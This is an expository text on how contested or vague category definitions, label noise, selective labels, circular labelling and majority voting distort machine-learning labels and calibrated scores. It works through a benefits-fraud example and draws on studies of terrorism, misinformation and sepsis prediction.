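The managers who disagree about the unopened letters have a different problem. Each has a definition that gives a clear answer, and the answers conflict. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) tried to explain how some disputes of this kind can go on forever even though both sides have respectable arguments.

Gallie imagines a bowling game like skittles in which the champions are whichever team plays best, but there are no scores or judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" and try to win over everyone else. All the teams learned by imitating the same earlier players, so they are playing the same game, but they disagree about which skill matters most.

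An essentially contested concept, as Gallie defines it, describes a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and what it takes to achieve it can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept and has some appreciation of their criteria. Gallie adds two conditions to separate these concepts from plain confusion. All sides must recognise a common exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. Gallie's examples include art, social justice and democracy. Some people think democracy is mainly the power to remove a government, while others put equal access to office or active participation first.

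Gallie thinks people can change sides for good reasons. A brilliant performance by the speed team may convert a wavering supporter of another team, and even the people it doesn't convert can see its force.

Gallie anticipates the objection that the disputants are using one word for several concepts and would have nothing to argue about if they separated them. Gallie replies that they all recognise the same exemplar, but this reply works better for some of the examples than for others. Gallie admits that art has several independent traditions, and leaves open whether competition over the word "democracy" improves democracy or only increases conflict. Clarke makes another criticism, described in the Wikipedia article *Essentially contested concept*. Calling a concept contested only reports that people argue about it, while calling it contestable attributes at least part of the argument to the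 concept itself. For example, a heated meeting about fraud might have more to do with the office's budget than with the concept of fraud.

"Fraud", "violent offence", "terrorist" and "misinformation" don't meet Gallie's conditions, because they name wrongs rather than achievements. They can still be contested in the ordinary sense that people have reasons for different definitions. The office could label lying and carelessness separately and train a model on each. That would make its data clearer, but the managers would probably keep arguing about which label should be called "fraud", because fraud cases go to a prosecutor.

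### Testing the distinctions on real categories

A single category, such as "violent offence", can raise all four kinds of doubt. An assault that the victim never reported is a hidden fact. A light shove during an argument may be a borderline case. People disagree about whether violence includes threats, or break-ins at occupied houses where nobody gets hurt. If a court keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have attacked someone if released. A team that dismissed the whole category as subjective would overlook the unreported assaults, some of which a survey of victims could uncover.

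Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which is usually a hidden fact but can also be vague. A claimant who half suspected that a new job affected their claim and avoided checking may have had no definite intention for an investigator to discover.

Yee (2025), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, finds no agreed definition of "terrorist". A review of more than 100 definitions suggested that they shared at most one element, violence. Many researchers defer to the Global Terrorism Database, which counts only non-state attackers, yet the first people called terrorists were in Robespierre's government. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, state actors killed civilians in nearly twice as many incidents as non-state actors, so a model that leaves out states would miss most of these incidents.

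Yee mainly objects that such models lack construct legitimacy, meaning that the construct itself is not justified, however well a model tracks it. Yee thinks legitimacy requires enough agreement on the definition among the people it affects, so a model could reproduce an agency's list of terrorists perfectly and still lack it. For drone strikes, those people include citizens of the countries where the strikes take place.

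Yee concludes that governments should use machine learning, at most, to identify specific people already deemed terrorists. Classifying Osama bin Laden requires no general theory of terrorism, but someone still has to decide who else goes on the list, and the less obvious names will again raise the question of how to define terrorism.

Some of Yee's evidence concerns hidden facts or prevented outcomes rather than definitions. The attackers are unknown in nearly half of the attacks that the Global Terrorism Database records for 2002 to 2019, and better investigations could identify some of them without any agreement on what terrorism is. Yee also mentions a demonstrably incompetent man who was convicted of possessing castor beans, allegedly for making ricin. We can't observe whether he would ever have hurt anyone, because he was convicted first.

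Yee's earlier *Machine learning, misinformation, and citizen science* (2023) makes a similar case about "misinformation". Researchers have variously defined it as false information, as claims that contradict the scientific consensus, and as claims that contain fallacies. In a survey of 4,407 people in four countries, as many as 69% thought of it as information designed to mislead, and about 43% as information presented as fact rather than opinion or rumour. The labellers vary too. One project used a list of low-credibility sources from organisations it trusted, another paid crowd workers, and a Chinese project relied partly on Xinhua, the state news agency. Yee wants labellers to be representative of the people a model affects, and those people to consent to the model as far as possible.

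This argument is most persuasive for misleading posts, because whether a true statement is misleading depends partly on what its readers want to know. It is less persuasive for questions of fact, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Yee cites the media's changing treatment of that claim as a sign that misinformation is not a stable phenomenon. But the virus's origin is a hidden fact, so if "misinformation" means "false", only the evidence changed and the claim's true label stayed the same. The true label can change if "misinformation" means "contrary to the scientific consensus".

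This view has a surprising consequence, which Yee accepts. If an isolated community of astrologers, all in agreement, trained a model to flag criticism of astrology as misinformation, Yee would call the model construct valid, even if it also flagged a correct warning that an asteroid was about to hit the Earth. The astrologers' agreement may determine what they mean by "misinformation", but it doesn't make the warning false.

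### "No fact of the matter, so no labelling error"

Yee also argues that the label "terrorism" reflects the values of the people judging a violent act, and not a feature of the act itself. Someone who accepts that might conclude that nobody can mislabel an act as terrorism. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A labelling error is a difference between the recorded label and the true label.
2. A case has a true label only if there is a fact about whether it belongs to the target category.
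3. If a category is vague or contested, there is no such fact.
4. So labels for vague or contested categories cannot be wrong.

The conclusion follows, but premise 3 is false as it stands, because vague and contested categories have clear cases. An office that labels an on-time report "seriously late" has made a mistake on any theory of vagueness. A label can also be wrong on any definition of "terrorist". Yee quotes a whistleblower from the American drone programme who said analysts sometimes discovered, months or years later, that a phone they had linked to a target was really his mother's.

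Limiting premise 3 to borderline and disputed cases would limit the conclusion to those cases too, and some labels there could still be wrong. For example, if the office labels a 40-day report "yes" and an otherwise identical 45-day report "no", at least one label is wrong under every possible cut-off.

Epistemicists reject even the limited version of premise 3, since they think borderline cases have true labels. Dworkin rejects it for most legal questions. Suppose a law makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and people disagree about whether a contract signed on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Dworkin argues that the question may well have a right answer. Nobody is certain whether Richard III murdered the princes, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about it. He also notes that judges must enforce valid contracts and must not enforce invalid ones, and that lawyers treat every contract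 as one or the other. He thinks questions with no right answer are extremely rare in a mature legal system.

Timothy Endicott disagrees, arguing in *Vagueness in Law* that the law itself is vague, so judges cannot always decide a case by giving effect to rights the parties already have. One could add that a judge's duty to choose between two verdicts doesn't show that either was correct beforehand. Dworkin's argument seems strongest for a label like "guilty of fraud under this statute", where a court must convict or acquit, and much weaker for "harmful text", where no institution has to reach a verdict. Even if Dworkin or the epistemicists are right, the office gains little in practice, because it would have no way to count the errors in its borderline labels.

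It can do more by supplying the missing fact itself. If it announces that "seriously late" means 43 days or more for the purpose of deciding whom to visit at home, then anyone who labels a 40-day report "yes" has made an error that others can check. Whether 43 days is a good cut-off depends on the purpose, and one that works for home visits could be a poor one for prosecutions. In the English case of Garner v Burr, the magistrates and the Lord Chief Justice all knew what "vehicle" meant, but they disagreed about whether a chicken coop on wheels was one under a rule that required pneumatic tyres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* suggests that the answer might have been different if the rule had imposed a tax on vehicles.

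Stipulating a meaning can also change the question. If someone declares that "decapitate" means "remove a head", then cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, but this doesn't answer the original question. If the office declares that leaving letters unopened is "fraud", its labels become easier to check but may no longer record what the managers were arguing about.

The argument holds for one kind of case, at least for people who reject hidden cut-offs. Suppose one office sets its cut-off at 35 days and another at 55, and both apply their cut-offs without error. A claimant who reports 40 days late gets a visit from one office but not the other. Neither office has mislabelled the claimant, so correcting errors would not remove the difference. Researchers who study label indeterminacy have begun to test how many people such choices affect.

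## Label noise and the assumption of a true label

Machine-learning researchers have their own theory of faulty labels, in which every case has a true label, labellers sometimes record a different one, and the differences are label noise. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) state the assumption explicitly in *Confident Learning*: "there exists, for every example, a latent, true label", where "latent" means hidden. The assumption is natural for the claimant with a secret second job, but harder to accept for the one with the unopened letters. Still, the theory explains exactly how wrong labels distort a model's scores and what a developer needs to know to undo the distortion, so it is best to apply it first to a case that fits the assumption.

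### Two flip rates

Suppose the benefits office has agreed that fraud means hiding income on purpose. The true label, Y, is 1 for claimants who did so and 0 for everyone else. The recorded label, Ỹ, is the investigators' finding. Two flip rates connect them:

- *a* = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1), the rate at which investigators miss claimants who hid income.
- *b* = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0), the rate at which they wrongly mark claimants who did not.

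Noise is symmetric if both classes are mislabeled at the same rate, as might happen if a clerk sometimes ticks the wrong box by accident. It is class-conditional if the rate can differ between classes but is the same for every case within a class. Northcutt and colleagues consider the class-conditional assumption reasonable for many datasets, because labeling mistakes tend to depend on the class. For example, people mistake a leopard for a jaguar more often than for a bathtub.

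Noise is instance-dependent if the error rates also vary from case to case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which doctors are more likely to mislabel than a clear one. The office's investigators might similarly miss more lies in a self-employed person's accounts than in an employee's payslips. According to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), random human slips are probably easy to fix, but errors on cases that people find hard seem harder.

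### From the true probability to the recorded one

Take a group of claimants with identical features, and assume class-conditional noise. Let "true" be the share who hid income and "recorded" the share whom investigators mark as fraud. The marked claimants include a fraction 1 − *a* of those who hid income and a fraction *b* of those who did not:

recorded = (1 − *a*) × true + *b* × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms gives

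recorded = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true + *b*

Suppose investigators miss 30% of the people who hid income (*a* = 0.30) and wrongly mark 5% of the others (*b* = 0.05), and that 60% of this group hid income. Of every 100 members, 60 hid income, and investigators mark 42 of them. They also mark 2 of the other 40, for a total of 44. The formula gives the same rate, 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.44. A model that learns these labels perfectly will give everyone in the group a score of 0.44.

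Someone who knows both rates can run the formula backwards:

true = (recorded − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) = (0.44 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.60

With these rates, the formula gives recorded probabilities between 0.05 and 0.70, so a score of 0.70 would mean that everyone in the group hid income. A recorded probability of one half corresponds to a true probability of about 0.69. If the office treats only scores above one half as "fraud", it will therefore clear the whole example group, although most of its members hid income. Symmetric noise leaves a probability of one half unchanged but moves all others towards it.

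Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) prove in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that, if *a* + *b* is less than 1, the best rule for the recorded labels ranks cases in the same order as the best rule for the true labels, and only the thresholds differ. With unlimited data, an office could therefore ignore this kind of noise when deciding which files to open first, but not when reading its scores as probabilities. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the recorded label carries no information about the true one, and if the sum is greater than 1, the order reverses.

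### Correcting for known rates

A model learns by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for predictions that don't match the labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to change the penalty so that, averaged over the labelling errors, it equals the penalty that correct labels would have given. With the office investigators' error rates, a file marked "fraud" would receive 1.46 times the normal penalty for a "fraud" case minus 0.46 times the penalty for a "no fraud" case. An unmarked file would receive 1.08 times the "no fraud" penalty minus 0.08 times the "fraud" penalty.

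Their second method keeps the ordinary loss but gives mistakes on "yes" and "no" labels different weights. This moves the threshold from one half to (1 − *a* + *b*) / 2, which is the probability of a "yes" label when the true probability of "yes" is one half. For the office, it is 0.375. On one artificial dataset, both methods were more than 88% accurate even after the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. The researchers could measure this because they still had the original labels, but the office has no such originals.

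Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the approach to neural networks with many classes. They put the flip rates in a table called the transition matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. "Backward" correction adjusts the loss, as Natarajan and colleagues did, while "forward" correction adjusts the network's prediction before comparing it with the recorded label. For example, forward correction converts a prediction of 0.60 for a claimant to 0.44. Training then rewards the network for getting the true probability right. Forward correction generally worked better in their experiments, and the weakest step was estimating the matrix.

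Northcutt and colleagues used the class-conditional assumption to look for individual mislabelled cases. Their method, confident learning, needs only the recorded labels and a model's scores for cases it was not trained on. It first sets a threshold for each class: the average "fraud" score among files labelled "fraud", say 0.55, and the average "no fraud" score among files labelled "no fraud", say 0.80. Suppose a file labelled "no fraud" has a fraud score of 0.62 and therefore a no-fraud score of 0.38. Only the fraud score reaches its threshold, so the method counts the file as a probable fraud case with the wrong label. It uses these counts to estimate how often each kind of labelling error occurs. The developer then removes the files most likely to be mislabelled and retrains the model.

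Even a perfect estimate of the noise rates would not reveal which labels are wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) emphasises that a developer who knows how the noise arises still does not know which labels were flipped. In the example group, investigators left 56 of every 100 claimants unmarked, and 18 of those hid income. The office can calculate that an unmarked claimant has about a 32% chance of having hidden income, but it cannot tell from this which claimants did.

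### What a developer has to know

The correction formulas need *a* and *b*, and the recorded labels alone do not determine them. Suppose the office has three groups of claimants, with recorded fraud rates of 5%, 44% and 70%. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | *a* | *b* | True rate where 5% recorded | True rate where 44% recorded | True rate where 70% recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
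| Investigators miss many and wrongly mark a few | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Investigators miss some and never wrongly mark anyone | 0.20 | 0 | 6% | 55% | 88% |
| Investigators make no errors | 0 | 0 | 5% | 44% | 70% |

More files of the same kind would not distinguish between the three explanations, since all three predict the same recorded labels. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) gives a general version of this example, in which two different combinations of error rates and true distribution produce exactly the same data. In statistical terms, the error rates are not identifiable.

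The most direct remedy is to find out the truth for some cases. If the office thoroughly reinvestigated 400 randomly chosen files and found 100 claimants who hid income, 30 of whom the original investigators had missed, it would estimate *a* as 30/100, or 0.30. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) presents this ratio of counts as the ideal calculation, but turns to estimation because clean labels are usually unavailable.

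Without clean labels, researchers have to assume something about the true ones. Patrini and colleagues assume that each class has at least one "perfect example", a kind of case that certainly belongs to it, which later papers call an anchor point. If every claimant with certain features hid income, then the share of them that investigators fail to mark must be *a*. Only the first explanation in the table fits this assumption, because its true rates reach 0% and 100%.

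The assumption is difficult to test. Blanchard and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that neither class's distribution of features is partly made up of the other's. They prove that whenever the two recorded classes differ at all, exactly one solution satisfies this assumption and keeps the total noise below the limit. That solution has the most noise that the data allow. A method based on this assumption will therefore always return an answer, and no set of recorded labels can show the assumption to be false. If the investigators make no errors and fraud is simply hard to predict, the method will attribute the unpredictability to errors by the investigators.

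More recent work has relaxed the assumptions or made the estimates more reliable. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaces anchor points with the requirement that the true probabilities be spread widely enough across cases. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a formula similar to logistic regression links the features to the true label, and they estimate the flip rates and the true probabilities together. They wanted the probabilities because some users need to limit one kind of error, such as approving fraudulent loans, while the methods of Natarajan, Patrini and their colleagues aim at overall accuracy.

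With anchor points, one badly estimated score can spoil the whole matrix. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. Their method finds a group of cases, of some minimum size, in which a given label is as common as possible, and estimates the flip rates from that group. They prove how large the error can be for a finite number of cases, which they believe is the first such result for this problem. Larger groups give steadier counts but are less pure. If 10% of the purest group the office can find did not hide income, investigators will have marked 63.5% of the group rather than 70%. The office will then estimate *a* as 0.365 instead of 0.30, and collecting more files would not remove that error.

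All of these methods assume that flip rates depend only on the true class. The problem is worse when the rates vary from case to case, because each group of claimants can have its own *a* and *b*. *MIND* (2026) still describes this as a core challenge, and avoids it by assuming that the errors follow a limited number of patterns. Another option is to label each case several times. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three informative, independent labels per case are enough to recover case-dependent rates, but two are not.

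### Cases with no label at all

A developer who corrects for noise assumes that every past case has a label, right or wrong. But the benefits office investigates only some of its late reports, so it has findings only for those. These are selective labels, which exist only for cases that someone earlier chose to investigate, release or treat. If the office enters "no fraud" for every file it never opened, it turns the missing labels into noise. Every uninvestigated claimant who hid income is then mislabeled, and the pattern of errors depends on whatever led investigators to choose some files over others.

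*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several alternatives for defendants whom a judge kept in jail, and who therefore had no chance to miss a court date. A developer can leave these defendants out, or assign them the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. A third method gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. In the benefits office, if investigators open one in ten of the employees' files, each opened file would count ten times. Weighting works only if the data include everything that influenced the investigators' choices. According to the paper, every option rests on assumptions nobody can verify, so "no single approach can be considered definitively correct".

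Selective labels are one of five reasons why a label can differ from its target, according to Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*. They use causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, to separate the five:

- *Outcome measurement error*: the label records something systematically different from the target, as when investigators miss well-hidden income.
- *Intervention effects*: an earlier decision changed the outcome. Claimants who received reminders reported on time, and a model trained on their files will treat similar people as low-risk even if the reminders stop.
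- *Selective labels*: the office sees the outcome only under the decision it actually took.
- *Selection bias*: facts about the cases influenced that decision. If investigators prefer self-employed claimants, the labelled files are not typical of the rest.
- *Confounding*: something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. A caseworker may have opened a file because the claimant sounded evasive on the phone, and evasive claimants may also be more likely to lie. No weighting by recorded features can fully correct for this.

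The last four arise only when a decision can affect the outcome. An annotator who rates a comment as toxic does not change the comment, so only measurement error applies. The rates *a* and *b* also describe only measurement error, so an office that has estimated them perfectly may still be using files distorted by the other four.

Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. A measurement model connects the target to the available data, and a prediction model then learns to predict the result. Held-out cases test only the second step. Developers often skip the first step without noticing, and so implicitly assume that the label and the target are the same. That assumption was present in 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of a model.

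Guerdan and colleagues recommend exposing it with the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed, in which one imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what problems would remain. A model that perfectly predicted the investigators' findings would miss every lie they miss, and it would not settle the managers' argument over the unopened letters.

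### Treating a contested label as a noisy one

A developer might still hope the office can use the same tools when people disagree about what counts as fraud. The office would treat people's labels as imperfect readings of the true answer, estimate the error rates and correct for them.

Suppose a group of claimants has a recorded fraud rate of 44%. Under one manager's definition, 80% of them are fraud cases, and under another's, 20% are. The first manager can say that investigators missed 45% of the fraud cases and wrongly marked nobody, since 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44. The second can say that investigators caught every fraud case and wrongly marked 30% of the rest, since 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.44. Both accounts fit the records. If each group may have its own flip rates, then rates that fit the records can be found for any definition and any group whose recorded and defined rates both lie strictly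 between 0 and 1. They can always be chosen so that *a* + *b* is less than 1.

Li and colleagues make the same point with matrices. They factor the transition matrix for a case as T(x) = T₁(x)T₂(x) and apply T₂ to the true probabilities. The result can serve equally well as the "true" probabilities, with T₁ as the noise. They use this only as a reason to study simpler noise, but T₂ can just as well represent a change of definition. In that case, we cannot tell from the recorded labels how much of T(x) comes from the change of definition and how much from errors.

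A sample of clean labels would identify the rates, but somebody has to decide what "clean" means. Suppose the office rechecks 200 files and everyone agrees on what the claimants did. Investigators had marked as fraud 45 of the 60 who lied, 30 of the 40 who left their letters unopened and 5 of the 100 who made honest mistakes. The office then uses the formula to correct a recorded probability of 0.44.

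| Definition of fraud | Fraud cases | *a* | *b* | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and unopened letters | 100 | 25/100 = 0.25 | 5/100 = 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Lies only | 60 | 15/60 = 0.25 | 35/140 = 0.25 | 0.38 |

Both rows use the same labels, facts and formula, but the corrected probability is above one half in one row and below it in the other. The results differ because correction moves a score towards a target, and the managers have two different targets.

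The 25% rate of wrong marks in the second row is an average of 75% for unopened letters and 5% for honest mistakes. When apparent errors concentrate in one recognisable kind of file like this, the labellers may be using a different definition, but the files may also just be hard to investigate. Only evidence from outside the labels can distinguish these explanations. The office could read the instructions it gave investigators and ask them why they marked the unopened-letter cases as they did. It could also show them the facts they had missed. An investigator who changes a label after learning about a second bank account had made an error, while one who learns nothing new and keeps the label is probably using a different definition.

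Collecting more labels per case does not solve this problem. Models that estimate each annotator's error rates from repeated labels, such as Dawid and Skene's, infer a hidden category that would explain the pattern of agreement. If three investigators learned the broad definition from the same manager, the inferred category will follow that definition, and a fourth investigator who uses the narrow one will look inaccurate.

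Confident learning can also count a label as an error when the problem lies in the class definitions. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles were wrongly labelled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels were true, and Northcutt and colleagues recognise that the two classes overlap. They also found two separate classes for the same kind of swimsuit, and they present finding such problems as one of the method's uses.

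The best defence of noise models is that they work once somebody has fixed a definition. Under the 43-day cut-off for "seriously late", a clerk who types the wrong date creates an ordinary error, and the office can recheck a few hundred files, estimate the flip rates and correct its scores. It can do the same for deliberate concealment if it specifies what evidence would establish it and investigates some files at random. Even while the managers disagree, the office can run the correction once for each definition. In the example, this would show that changing the definition moves the probability from 0.38 to 0.56, and that investigators miss a quarter of the fraud cases under either definition.

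## How a doubtful definition produces confident scores

Suppose the benefits office keeps accurate records, but its managers disagree about what counts as fraud. A model trained on those records often gives confident scores even to the claims they disagree about, because training fits the scores to whichever labels the office recorded, and those labels usually don't show the disagreement.

### Log loss and the recorded label

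Most models that predict probabilities learn by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss for a score of *s* is −log *s* if the label is "yes" and −log(1 − *s*) if it is "no". Confident scores that disagree with the label therefore produce a large loss. A score of 0.9, for example, gives a loss of 0.11 when the label is "yes" and 2.30 when it is "no".

Take a group of claims with identical inputs. The model cannot tell them apart, so it gives them all the same score. If a share *p* of them carry the label "fraud", the average cost is

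L(*s*) = −*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*)

and the slope of this curve is

L′(*s*) = (*s* − *p*) / (*s*(1 − *s*))

The slope is negative when *s* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at *s* = *p*. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) relies on the general version of this result, which is that log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) each have a unique minimum at the probability of the label given the inputs. If each group's score equals its *p*, the model is calibrated. The calculation uses only the recorded labels, so calibration always means that the scores match the rates of those labels.

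Real models only approximate this. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example in which logistic regression reaches its lowest possible log loss and is still badly calibrated, because the true probabilities jump from 0 to one half to 1 and a smooth logistic curve can't follow the jumps. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if no simple, smooth adjustment of its finished scores would reduce the loss by much. They think this may explain why many modern neural networks are well calibrated. A real fraud model might therefore give a group of claims a score of 0.86 when the ideal score is 0.90, but correcting that error would only bring the score closer to the share of claims with the label.

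### Three calibrated scores for the same claim

Suppose the office has 100 late-reported claims with identical model inputs, and it checks each claim's file against its three candidate definitions of fraud. Ninety of the claims count as fraud under *any overpayment*, 40 under *overpayment after a warning*, and 5 under *proven intent*. The office trains one model on each set of labels. The three models give each claim scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.05 respectively, and each model is perfectly calibrated to its own labels.

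The next table gives the average log loss of each score against each set of labels.

| Score | Against *any overpayment* | Against *overpayment after a warning* | Against *proven intent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | **0.33** | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.88 | **0.67** | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 2.70 | 1.23 | **0.20** |

Each score has the lowest loss in its own column. The office can use the losses to see which score fits which labels, but not to choose between the columns. Correcting for flip rates would not help it choose either, because the office needs a definition before it can make the correction.

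The same claimant, on the same facts, can receive a fraud probability of 0.90 or 0.05, and both scores look confident. A caseworker who sees 0.90 will probably treat the claimant as a likely fraudster, while one who sees 0.05 may never open the file.

The scores also depend on the model's inputs. The score is 0.40 only because the inputs omit whether the office had warned the claimant. Suppose it had warned 45 of the 100, including the 40 whose claims meet the definition. If a developer adds past warnings to the inputs, the warned claimants score 40/45, or 0.89, and everyone else scores 0. The scores are now much more confident, although nobody has learned whether the definition of fraud should take warnings into account.

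### A sharp line through borderline cases

The effect is strongest when the inputs fully determine the label. Suppose the office wants to find "serious" cases and defines them as claims overpaid by more than £3,000. Its staff agree that £2,000 is not serious and that £4,000 is, but they consider everything in between borderline. The model's inputs include the amount overpaid.

For any given amount, the share of claims with the label is now either 0 or 1. A logistic model with the right cut-off gives the score

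*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(amount − 3,000)))

where *k* sets how steeply the score rises. With *k* = 0.01, claims overpaid by £2,900 and £3,100 score 0.27 and 0.73, which might look like a sensible expression of doubt. But every claim is already on the correct side of one half, so a steeper curve always reduces the loss. With *k* = 0.1, the same two claims score 0.00005 and 0.99995. Only limits on the training, such as stopping early or penalising large weights, keep the scores from getting closer still to 0 and 1.

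If the office had set the cut-off at £2,500 instead of £3,000, the claim overpaid by £2,900 would have scored almost 1 instead of almost 0. Suppose its staff consider every cut-off from £2,000 to £4,000 equally defensible. The claim is then serious under 45% of them. That figure could help a caseworker, but the model cannot learn it because the office applied only one cut-off to the training data. A score near 0 or 1 reflects confidence about which side of £3,000 the claim falls on, but a caseworker may read it as confidence about whether the case is serious.

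### Labels made from the inputs

Medical researchers call this problem circularity. It arises when developers give a model the same measurements that were used to compute its labels. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) demonstrates it with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors' agreed definition, Sepsis-3, combines a suspected infection with organ failure. The definition measures organ failure with the SOFA (sequential organ failure assessment) score, which applies fixed thresholds to laboratory values and other measurements. According to *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021), a review of 22 studies on predicting sepsis found that all but one took their labels from a consensus definition of this kind.

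Hagmann and colleagues used records from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. They began with the liver part of SOFA, which depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A patient gets 0 points up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, 1 point up to 1.9, and so on to a maximum of 4. They fitted a generalised additive model, which adds together a separate curve for each input, so a reader can see what each one contributes. Without bilirubin, the model used all four of the other available laboratory values and explained 26% of the variation in the labels. With bilirubin, it explained 100%. The bilirubin curve rose in steps at the official thresholds, and the other curves went flat.

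A neural network trained on all 43 available measurements predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy on held-out data. With bilirubin hidden, the same network predicted 0 points for almost everyone, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly the share of patients whose score was 0. A network trained without bilirubin from the start reached 76%. The first network reached 97% by applying a published table of bilirubin thresholds, which a hospital could do without machine learning.

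For sepsis itself, a single input, suspected infection, explained 98% of the variation, because nearly every patient with a suspected infection in this dataset also met the organ-failure criterion. The researchers identified suspected infections from the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood culture. A model that reproduces this label therefore mostly detects that doctors are already treating or testing the patient for an infection, which makes it of little use as an early warning.

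Circularity differs from leakage, a better-known error in which a developer trains a model on information it should not have, such as events that happened after the prediction. Bilirubin is a legitimate input, because doctors are right to look at it, but using it both to make the label and to predict that label is circular. Circularity also occurs outside medicine. In their teaching slides, Riezler and Hagmann describe a patent-search dataset in which a document's relevance grade depended on whether, and how, a patent cited it. A model given the citations as inputs could reproduce the grades perfectly from them alone, without using the similarity of the texts.

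Predicting the future doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because a patient's bilirubin today is usually close to tomorrow's, and researchers often fill gaps in the records by repeating the last value. Hagmann and colleagues suggest either keeping the defining measurements out of the inputs or forecasting those measurements and then applying the definition to the forecast. An earlier paper, *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019), takes its labels from clinicians' judgement, so they don't follow mechanically from the inputs.

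None of these remedies improves the definition. If the benefits office removes the amount from the model's inputs, the scores will become less extreme, because the model will have to infer from other facts whether a claimant was overpaid by more than £3,000. But they will still be estimates of who is above that threshold. If the office leaves the amount in, the amount alone predicts the label perfectly, so the model will not use a claimant's history or letters, even though these might be good evidence of intent.

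### What a majority vote removes

The office could have several investigators label each file to preserve their doubts, but developers commonly reduce such labels to a majority vote before training, which discards the doubt. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that a model trained on majority votes is calibrated roughly to the probability that a label wins the vote.

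Suppose each investigator independently has a 70% chance of calling a certain kind of claim fraud. A model trained on individual labels should give such claims a score of 0.70. If the label is instead the majority vote of three investigators, 78% of such claims will be labeled fraud, so the model should give 0.78. The score rises to 0.84 with five investigators, 0.92 with eleven, and above 0.999 with 101. Adding investigators raises the score without making any of them more certain.

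In the main case that Cheng and colleagues analyse, the weights of a logistic model trained on majority votes grow with the square root of the number of labellers, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. A model trained on all the individual labels stays calibrated. In their experiments on real data, majority votes also led to worse calibration. But voting can be the more robust way to learn the boundary between the classes when the developer has the wrong model of how people label.

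Adjusting the scores after training can make the problem worse if the adjustment uses the same votes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on an artificial dataset with three clusters of cases. The simulated annotators were unanimous on two clusters and split 70 to 30 on the middle one, where the majority vote always went to the larger side. The researchers trained a network on the votes and then applied temperature scaling, a standard method that makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme by adjusting one number. The network's calibration error against the votes fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, which a developer with only the votes would have recorded as an improvement. But its error against the labels of randomly chosen annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the scaling had made it more confident about the middle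 cluster.

The share of votes is not always the right score. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining labels on 39 datasets that also had reference labels. Vote shares tended to be underconfident, meaning that an answer chosen by 70% of people matched the reference label more than 70% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates how reliable each labeller is, tended to be overconfident. If one of the answers is correct and most labellers can recognise it, a 70% majority is good evidence for that answer, and a score above 0.70 is reasonable. But if the investigators are split because they define fraud differently, there may be no correct answer. The vote counts look the same in both situations, so the office has to know why its investigators disagree before it can interpret the counts.

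### How much a held-out test can show

In each of these examples, the model would do well on held-out cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out what such a result supports. A test gives the model's average error on a sample of cases. This is a sound estimate of its average error on new cases only if the developer kept the test cases out of the model's development, drew them independently from the same population as the new cases, and collected enough of them. The estimate then holds for the learning problem the developer set, which includes how labels are assigned.

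Freiesleben and Zezulka set further conditions for conclusions about the task itself, such as detecting fraud, and group them under content validity. The learning problem must capture the essential aspects of the task, the data must represent the relevant classes, and the measure of error must reflect what good performance means. A larger test set doesn't help with any of these. If the office tests its *any overpayment* model on 100,000 more claims, it will know very precisely how well the model predicts overpayments, but it still won't know how well the model detects fraud.

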